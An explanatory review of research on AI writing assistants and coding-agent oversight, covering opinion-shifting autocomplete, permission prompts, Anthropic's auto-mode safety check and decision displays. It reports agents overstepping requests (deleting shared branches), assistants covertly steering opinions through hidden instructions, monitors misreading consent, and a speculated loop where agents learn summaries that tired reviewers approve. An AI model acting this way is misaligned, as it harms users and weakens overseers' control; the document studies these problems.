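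Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested what happens when the suggestions favour one side. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like the discussion site Reddit. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, based on the 2020 language model GPT-3, with hidden instructions to support or criticise social media. The team repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence because the model otherwise tended to follow people who argued strongly for the other side.

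Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants who wrote without an assistant argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those who used the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and this explains part of the result. The effect on the text was largest among participants who took less than 160 seconds. But it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting a suggestion.

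The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Each shift was about 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small.

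Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, and 30% of those who disagreed. (Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's earlier views only after the task, when the assistant might already have coloured their memory of them.)

People don't lose autonomy when a good argument changes their minds, and the assistant may have supplied some good arguments, but a follow-up suggests that these weren't the whole explanation. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Suggestions favouring the tests moved people's attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read the AI's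 arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes moved less.

Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions. These users wrote every word themselves, so control over the words was not enough to protect their opinions.

The second experiment tested whether telling people about the assistant's bias reduced its influence. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while people without one didn't move. The researchers told some users about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift.

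A general warning may fail because people still don't know which of their thoughts to distrust. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each biased suggestion would work better, but that would require software that can recognise the bias and a company willing to disclose it.

In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman says that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That may be true of a very close election, but the experiments measured attitudes soon after writing, not votes, and the researchers had deliberately slanted the suggestions. An ordinary assistant would probably have less influence on views about any one political question, but it could still shift them in a consistent direction without anyone having planned it.

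### Favourite foods and a letter to the boss

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which the researchers had not told to favour any culture.

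The first food the model suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figure it suggested was never the one the participant wrote about. Most people ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they already had in mind. Three of the 36 Indians who had AI suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 who didn't, but these numbers are too small to prove much.

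The descriptions changed more. One Indian participant writing without AI described the festival of Diwali as a time when the family worshipped the goddess Laxmi and lit earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lamps and fireworks but left out the worship and called it a time "filled with happiness and warmth". A participant without AI described biryani made in the Malabar style with nutmeg and served with lemon pickle and date chutney, while one with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues selected these examples, and different people wrote them, so they illustrate the change but are weak evidence for it.

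Better evidence comes from a program that the team trained to tell whether an Indian or an American had written an essay. It was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without AI and 83.5% for essays written with it. For the emails to the boss, which don't mention festivals or food, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, although it was trained on only 65 AI-assisted emails. Essays also became more alike within each country. The Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' style more than the reverse, but both effects were small.

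Whether Indian or American participants gained more speed from AI depends on the measure. Indian participants took 35% less time with AI (180 seconds per task instead of 278), and Americans about 30% less (161 instead of 232). The difference between the two savings could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless report greater gains for Americans, because Americans scored higher on overall writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. That measure tends to be lower for people who accept many suggestions. The team limited the comparison to essays with seven or fewer accepted suggestions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

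The Indian and American participants seem to have saved a similar share of their time, but the Indians gave up more of the writing to do so. On average, 53% of an Indian participant's text came from the AI, compared with 42% of an American's.

### Better text that feels less like one's own

A suggestion can also be a whole paragraph. Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, had 131 people in the United States each write three argumentative essays of at least 250 words: one alone, one with sentence suggestions and one with paragraph suggestions. Here suggestions appeared only when the writer pressed Tab, which brought up five options from GPT-3.

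| Compared with writing alone | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the essay (scale of 1 to 7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Writing speed | No clear change | A little under a fifth faster |
| Satisfaction with the result (1 to 20) | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Feeling of ownership (1 to 20) | −3.7 | −5.7 |

Paragraph suggestions produced the best essays but the weakest sense of ownership, which fell from about 19 points out of 20 to about 14. People found the work no less demanding. Dhillon and colleagues think single-sentence suggestions interrupted people's thinking, while paragraphs gave them a structure to adapt.

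The gain in quality is small, and practice may account for part of it. Participants did the three tasks in one of three orders, and the paragraph version came either first or straight after the sentence version, when people already knew how the tool worked. But GPT-3 wrote much less well than current models, so the same experiment today would probably show a larger gain.

People can feel that a text isn't theirs and still put their name on it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people produced postcards from New York in four ways: writing one themselves, changing up to 30 words of an AI-written one, choosing one of three AI-written ones, and taking an AI-written one exactly as it came. They then posted the cards on a website and filled in the author's name. They felt less ownership of each AI-written card than of the one they wrote, with no significant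 differences among the AI-written cards. Yet for each of these cards, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI as an author.

In a second experiment, 96 people accepted a card without changing it and picked its authors from a list that included the AI. This time 71 of them (74%) named the AI as an author. The two experiments differed in other ways, but seeing the AI on the list probably reminded people that they could credit it. When participants believed that a person called Sasha had written the card, 79 named a human ghostwriter.

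Some people who didn't credit the AI saw it as a tool, "just like we don't mark that we used Word or Google Docs". Another feared that friends would be offended by the lack of effort. Signing a postcard you didn't write isn't necessarily dishonest, since the signature mainly tells a friend who is thinking of them. Signing an opinion you didn't write is more misleading, because readers assume that you hold it and have thought about it.

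The writer may come to assume this too. One explanation for the opinion shifts is self-perception theory, which holds that people without firm attitudes infer them partly from their own behaviour. Someone who finds a paragraph praising standardised tests under their name may conclude that they favour the tests. This can't be the whole explanation, because some people's opinions shifted without their accepting any suggested words. They might still have written more favourable sentences of their own, however.

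### Which controls would help?

*Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) reviews 134 papers from HCI conferences and sorts the ways designers can give writers control into twelve kinds, from help with writing instructions for the AI to marks showing which words came from it. The main choices in designing a writing assistant are when it offers help, how much it offers and how the writer can steer it.

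**When help appears.** Zhang and colleagues could classify 106 systems. They judged that 52 acted only when called on or in direct response to the user, and that nine took the initiative. These counts are rough. For example, the review gives Dhillon and colleagues' tool as an example of an AI taking the initiative, although it waited for the writer to press Tab.

An assistant that waits for a request should help with the problem Bhat and colleagues found, because writers can finish a thought before they ask. But the AI can still influence them. Dhillon and colleagues' participants requested every suggestion and still rated the AI's influence on their opinions at about five or six out of 20. None of these experiments compared requested and automatic suggestions on the same task. The best indirect evidence is that people who got a chatbot only for the last third of a half-hour essay task wrote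 less one-sided essays. Asking writers to draft something before help appears would be a form of cognitive forcing, and would annoy people who only want to finish a routine email.

Shorter suggestions aren't reliably safer. Agarwal and colleagues limited suggestions to ten words, and the essays still became more alike. In Dhillon and colleagues' study, sentence suggestions reduced participants' sense of ownership less than paragraph suggestions did, but made the essays worse.

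Whether the suggestion is a finished answer may matter more. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without AI. Their text moved closer to the AI's mainly in an analytical task, where they received a complete answer, and less in a creative task, where they received a partial suggestion to build on. Since the type of help changed along with the task, either could explain the difference. For the email about Thursday, a partial suggestion might be a question about how much you want to explain, which would leave the decision about the play to you.

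The most common controls in writing assistants are accepting and rejecting suggestions. These give writers control over the words but less control over the ideas, because people must read a suggestion to reject it, and reading it may influence what they think. Agarwal and colleagues' participants rejected 88% of the suggestions they saw, most of them within half a second, but their writing still changed.

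Writers can also steer suggestions through the text they write. GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text before the cursor gave an Indian context, and GPT-3 tended to follow a writer's strongly argued opinions until Jakesch and colleagues added their second hidden instruction. Writers who draft the opening without the assistant therefore get suggestions that fit them better. But the company can override the writer's text with a hidden instruction, and nothing on the screen would show it. Agarwal and colleagues note that people using suggestions built into another program can't give the model their own instructions the way they could with a chatbot.

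Marking the text an AI wrote would help people credit the AI. Zhang and colleagues describe HALLMARK, which colours this text and keeps a history of what the writer did with it. But if a writer reads a suggestion, doesn't accept it, and then makes the same point in their own words, HALLMARK would mark the sentence as theirs. If they accepted no suggestions, the whole page would look like their own work, even if the suggestions had changed their mind.

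None of these experiments tested an assistant that lets the writer choose between opinions. Such an assistant could offer one suggestion supporting standardised tests and another opposing them. The writer would see that there was something to decide, though whoever built the assistant would still choose which two positions to offer.

### Writers who want the help

Most people may still be better off with suggestions than without them. Draxler and colleagues recount that early word-prediction programs were meant for people with cognitive or motor impairments, who could select a whole word instead of typing each letter. If typing a sentence takes someone several minutes, a slightly generic sentence may be much better than none, and prediction gives them more control over what they can say to others.

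In Dhillon and colleagues' experiment, paragraph suggestions also helped people who don't write regularly, improving their essays by 0.53 points, compared with 0.07 for regular writers. The experiment included too few professional writers to draw a conclusion about them. For an occasional writer complaining to a landlord, a stronger letter may be worth more than a feeling of ownership, because the writer's goal is to get the repair done.

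Second-language writers have a similar case. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work by Daniel Buschek and others suggesting that non-native speakers may find inline suggestions more appealing than native speakers do. In their own study, Indian participants accepted more suggestions than Americans did. The Indian participants' vocabulary was also more varied when they used AI, about as varied as the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues count this as a loss of difference between the two groups, but a writer who has struggled to find the right English word might call it an improvement.

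Both can be right, depending on the text. An Indian engineer asking an American manager for leave may want the email to sound like everyone else's, in which case it's good if a program can't guess the writer's country. The same engineer describing Diwali to a friend probably wants to keep the goddess and the lamps. An assistant can't tell which the writer wants from the words alone, so it would have to ask or offer a setting that people can change for each text.

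The evidence that suggestions help second-language writers do more is weaker than the evidence that people like suggestions. In Dhillon and colleagues' study, 93% of participants spoke English as their first language. Agarwal and colleagues measured speed, vocabulary and grammatical errors but did not have anyone rate the essays' quality, and the drop in errors among Indian writers was not statistically significant. In a better test, second-language writers would state what they want to say, then write with and without suggestions, and readers would report what they understood.

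## Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents, which use AI to write and change software, can delete files or alter a database before anyone has read what they are doing. Many therefore ask the user to approve or refuse each command before it runs, which keeps a person directly in control.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent searched the team's shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. A permission prompt before such a command runs gives the user a chance to refuse it.

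The user has to understand a command before deciding whether to allow it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show the raw command on a single line. If that command selected branches by pattern, the user would have to work out which branches matched. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with users' review of the agent contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. We can't tell from incident reports how often a prompt prevented an accident.

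### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are routine and someone who read every one closely might approve about as many. The two figures also measure different things, since rejecting a plan can mean asking for another approach. But people do seem to find the prompts tiresome. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs and change files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

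*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from a survey of 203 developers. They reported how often they approved seven types of action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands, without close review. For at least one type, 64% often did this. The share was similar, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. They may feel that they have checked the agent's work, but the code may not show that the agent deleted a file or leaked a password.

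Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and grow more casual. All of this is self-reported, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful ones, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

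Companies could easily mistake users' approval of permission prompts for trust. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, sends potentially harmful actions to a separate AI model for review instead of to the user. The model compares each action with what the user has asked for. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. Reading files and editing code inside the project skip this review because they do little harm or are easy to review later.

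To compare the automatic check with people, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

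The check blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed six that people refused.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Stopping a command if either the check or the person objected would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed, or 5%. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

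Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes three seconds. With no automatic check, people would answer about 74,000 prompts, taking about 61 hours, for each dangerous command they stopped. With the check already running, stopping each additional dangerous command would take about 1.75 million prompts and more than 1,400 hours. That might be worthwhile to save a company's customer database, but it would make more sense to prompt people only about commands that could destroy such a database.

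The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the decline could have occurred because people who approved quickly were more likely than careful readers to reach their fiftieth prompt. Even the early rate was low, so shorter sessions wouldn't have fixed the design.

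The 13.6% rate may not apply to all developers. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so they wouldn't have lost anything if a command deleted files, but they may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. All the planted commands were dangerous, so a check could score well by blocking nearly everything. That is unlikely here, because in an earlier Anthropic test the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff.

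In the same test, though, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but had wrongly treated something the user said or did as consent. The company concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

### When people read the prompts

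A second experiment suggests that people can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant tried 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action one by one. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten for the participants to decide. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information).

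| | Prompt for every action | Model passes on ten | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who saw every action stopped 60% of the unwanted ones. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient, and the participants' only job was to supervise. They also saw only 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue. But approving a $12 travel insurance policy that nobody asked for isn't necessarily a mistake, whereas approving a clearly dangerous command, as in Anthropic's tasks, almost always is.

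Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter with the ones that remained. Designers who hope that people will read carefully if they see fewer prompts may be disappointed, although the result could differ in a longer session.

Users who wrote their own rules were the least protected, even though this option seems to give them the most control. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. Yan can't say why they approved more than the other groups did, but having written the rules may have reassured them. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between them, so feeling in control was again a poor guide to how well users were protected.

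### Auto mode becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, a week after publishing the tester study, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, and anyone can switch back with a keystroke. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent can go back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

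The company also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the tester study but adds little to it. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience, caution or kind of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and sessions in the two modes may get flagged for different reasons.

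On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The company says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published data cover only Claude Code. The case for removing prompts is weaker in other apps. A person who can't interpret a shell command can still judge whether an email should go to their landlord, and Yan's participants stopped more than half of the unwanted actions in everyday tasks like this. Whether to send an email also depends on the sender's relationships and plans, which an automatic check can take into account only if the user has mentioned them.

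### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Many users had moved away from prompts long before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analysed how people used Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between one message from the user and the next.)

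Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent run, watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company attributes the rise in automatic approval to growing trust, which is plausible, but fatigue would produce the same rise. The increase in interruptions doesn't show which explanation is right, because users who have switched off the prompts must interrupt the agent to stop an action they could once have refused. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

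The most common reason for interrupting the agent was to give it missing context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five common reasons listed was a dangerous command. Wu and colleagues found similar results in their survey. 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% because of a risky command.

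People mostly step in to get the result they want, but auto mode wasn't built to steer the agent toward that result. It blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems, so an agent could spend an hour building the wrong feature without being blocked.

In the February study, Anthropic also argued that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The tester study supports that argument. Anthropic would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. But nobody has shown that experienced users do this well. The February study counted their interruptions but not the mistakes they failed to interrupt.

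### Approving a plan or approving each step

If people mainly care about what the agent sets out to do, asking them about the plan may be better than asking about each command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates from about 400,000 sessions that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A model sorted the decisions, so the figures are approximate. This difference would explain why people reject so many plans and so few commands. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also drafted plans with their agents, partly to make the work easier to supervise later.

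*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two kinds of involvement directly. In the study, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, with an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct or replace each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

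| | Neither | Edit the plan | Control each step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| Flawed plan: one step combined two transactions | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Good plan, but the agent then chose the wrong trip | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Good plan that the agent usually carried out well | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |

The groups didn't differ significantly across all six tasks combined, but the results varied by task. Editing the plan helped when the plan was wrong, and controlling the steps helped when the agent made a bad choice while carrying out a good plan. Neither kind of control made up for the lack of the other. Even with the kind that helped, most people missed the mistake. In the last row, people who could edit a good plan often made it worse.

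Participants trusted flawed plans because the plans looked plausible. Being involved also took more mental effort. The experiment used an older agent. With a better one, people would have fewer mistakes to fix, and their changes would be more likely to make a plan worse. But the participants were following somebody else's instructions, with one correct answer. Someone planning their own trip might change a plan because they would rather leave later, which would have counted as an error in this experiment.

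Designers can also put a few checkpoints between the plan and the finished work. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the agent's work at intermediate points reduced task time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

Some companies already vary supervision with the stakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that approval of every action is "already showing strain", and describes three levels of supervision in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. The user confirms actions with real-world consequences, has to watch actively while the agent is on sensitive sites such as email, and can't delegate some high-risk tasks. This resembles LookOut's rule for when to ask, with the designer setting the thresholds.

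Approval at any level is worth little if the agent then does something else. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the folders they were allowed to use but did more than they were asked. A plan could help if the software compared each action with it and asked the user about any departure from it. The user would then be judging a change of plan, which is easier than judging a line of code.

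### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object to how companies have designed human oversight of agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because agents produce more plans, explanations and actions than anyone can follow, and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. People also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the skills they would need to notice a mistake. This extends the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

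Companies may unintentionally make approval an even weaker sign that an agent's work is good. If a company counts approval as success and trains its agents on it, the agents could learn to write confident, simple summaries that tired people accept whether or not the work is good.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports the claim that people become less attentive during a session, but it can't show that they lose skills over months. The studies of learning with AI don't establish a permanent loss of skill either. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the training loop could happen, but they don't show that it has happened in any product.

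Their proposals treat the overseer's attention as something that a design can use up. They fall into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction | People record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent asks only where judgement is needed, and presents related changes together |
| Monitoring | The employer plants known errors and checks whether reviewers catch them |
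| Training | Reviewers regularly do the work without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving, and the employer doesn't reward sheer output |

Several of these would address problems that no permission prompt can solve. A developer who has to finish ten features by Friday has a reason to approve quickly, however clear the prompt is. Planting errors would also give an employer direct evidence about its own staff working in their own codebase, which Anthropic's study couldn't provide. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge individual employees.

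They also answer people who expect the problem to solve itself. They argue that users may not adapt as they did to search engines, because judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. Better displays may not be enough either, they argue, because people still need the attention and skill to use them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for reviewing an agent's work. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

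Anthropic and its critics both think that asking users to approve every command fails, and Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks in their proposals as a supplement to human review. But auto mode relieves users of reviewing commands, which they were doing badly, whereas the critics want employers and developers to make it possible for users to review them well. The critics' approach would take far more working time, and nobody has tested its six groups of measures together.

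The disagreement matters most when auto mode returns to manual approval, which it may do after a series of blocked actions. The user, who may not have looked at the session for an hour, then has to decide an unusually difficult case with little knowledge of what led up to it. A short account of the task so far and the blocked actions would help, but the user would still have to take the time to read it.

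## Showing users the choices an agent made for them

A user can approve an agent's plan and every command it runs and still get the wrong result, because the agent may have made a choice that appears in neither. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, give the example of a teacher who asks an agent the price of aquarium tickets for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine. The teacher checks that the agent's price matches the aquarium's website and fits the budget, then tells the agent to buy the tickets. On the day of the trip, the aquarium charges the group extra, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

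The price matched the request as written but was wrong for this teacher. The teacher had mentioned the children's ages, expecting them to affect the price, but hadn't thought of where they lived. A task is underspecified when several results satisfy the request but only some of them suit the person who made it.

Real users miss such assumptions too. In one study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a technology company had an agent compare annual passes with daily tickets for the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

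### Why a better agent can still choose wrongly

A more capable agent would read the aquarium's website more reliably, but it couldn't learn from the site where the children live. It could look for clues in the teacher's email or past requests. This would sometimes work, but it raises privacy concerns, and no record of a person covers everything. Otherwise, the agent has to detect that information is missing and ask the teacher.

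An agent that is good at a task may not know when to ask a person for information. In *HiL Bench*, AI models solved 75% to 89% of tasks when they had complete information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to judge when to ask a person for it. Training improved this judgement in one smaller model, so the gap may shrink. But even an agent with perfect judgement would need the teacher's answer.

People often leave out details that matter. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent, and picked out 203 cases in which the researcher had reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of these, the final question included information that the first had lacked, most often a limit such as a period, place or population. (The share would be lower for all questions, since many need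 no rewording.)

Wen and colleagues then removed such details from test questions and gave the shortened versions to three research agents. The answers still cited sources that supported their claims, but covered less of what the full questions asked for. The agents usually gave no sign that anything was missing. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and continued without asking. So checking an agent's sources, as the teacher did, won't reveal that it answered a slightly different question.

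### Sidecar: choices shown while the agent works

Many agents work for a minute or more before they produce a result, so the user has some time to catch a bad choice. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily agent users about how they spent this time. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running account of its reasoning hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phone or social media. Participants wanted help using the time, as long as it stayed in the background and didn't tell them what to do.

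A team from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the conversation with the agent. It collects the user's request, the agent's reasoning, and the code or images the agent has produced. Once it has collected enough, a second, faster AI model searches this material for choices that the request left open. Each choice appears as a short line under the heading "Decisions worth reviewing". Clicking the line opens a card that describes the choice and shows the code or reasoning behind it.

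For example, someone asks for an app that helps friends organise a shared meal, and the agent invents a formula for how many dishes a given number of guests will need. Sidecar lists the formula as a decision, and the user can open its card to see whether it makes sense. Sidecar also suggests ideas the agent hasn't started on, such as keeping track of allergies. Users can ask Sidecar questions and draft instructions in it, but it can't change the agent's work, so they have to send any instructions to the agent themselves.

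Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar with 16 people, who each did one task with it and one without. Half made small web apps and half made short videos. The ratings in the table are medians on a seven-point scale.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
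| Noticed choices they hadn't asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 (not significant) |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

People stayed with the task more, although the first row leaves out time on phones and in other programs. The results were weaker on the measures that matter most for Sidecar's purpose, as people didn't report noticing significantly more of the agent's unrequested choices or understanding significantly better what it was doing. With only 16 people, the test could easily have missed a real difference. In interviews afterwards, six people described catching unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted a different one and stepped in.

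The test can't show which part of Sidecar helped, because people got the decision cards, the suggested ideas and the chat together. People may have considered more alternatives mostly because of the suggested ideas. Pu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the finished apps and videos suited people better.

Mental demand doubled. People welcomed some of the extra thinking, but they also had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One participant said new suggestions kept arriving while they were still following up the last one. Another, a designer, got cards about an algorithm she was happy to leave to the agent, when she would rather have known where it got the spacing and the font. People don't want to make every choice themselves, so a good display would have to learn which ones they care about.

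The benefits could also fade. Each person had one session of about an hour, with tasks they had little reason to care about, and five said novelty was part of the appeal. The typical wait was about 75 seconds, so it was easy to stay and watch, but few people would watch an agent that runs for an hour.

### Agentic Path Maps: alternatives shown afterwards

For longer runs, the agent could finish first and then report what it had assumed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a display of this kind, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but the display didn't make people more accurate. One possible reason it didn't help more is that a line such as "assumed the family are not residents" doesn't tell the user how much the assumption affects the result.

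Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose showing users what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Their Agentic Path Maps display the points where the agent made a choice, the alternatives at each point and the result of each alternative. Here is what the teacher might see, with made-up prices.

| | Weekday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Children live in the state | $900 | $1,050 |
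| Children live elsewhere | $1,150 | $1,300 |

The teacher doesn't need to have thought of residency, because the table lists it and shows that it costs $250. But the number of paths grows quickly. Two choices with two options each give four paths, and five such choices give 32.

To see how designers might handle this, the team searched for research on related problems, such as comparing many possible analyses of the same data. They narrowed 2,402 papers to 56 that described a visual display of several options for people to interpret. From these they drew up eight things a designer has to decide:

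- why to show alternatives
- how the choices depend on one another
- whether the user or the agent generates and selects them
- when this happens
- how many to show
- what explanations to add
- what form the display takes
- what users can do with it

The list helps designers see their options, but it doesn't show which ones work. The team ran an experiment on one of the eight, the number of paths to show.

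### Weight of advice

The experiment used data analysis, where experts can reasonably analyze the same question in different ways and get different results. The 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. They considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether size helps capuchin monkeys win fights. For each question, the team had nine defensible analyses, whose results ranged from negative to positive.

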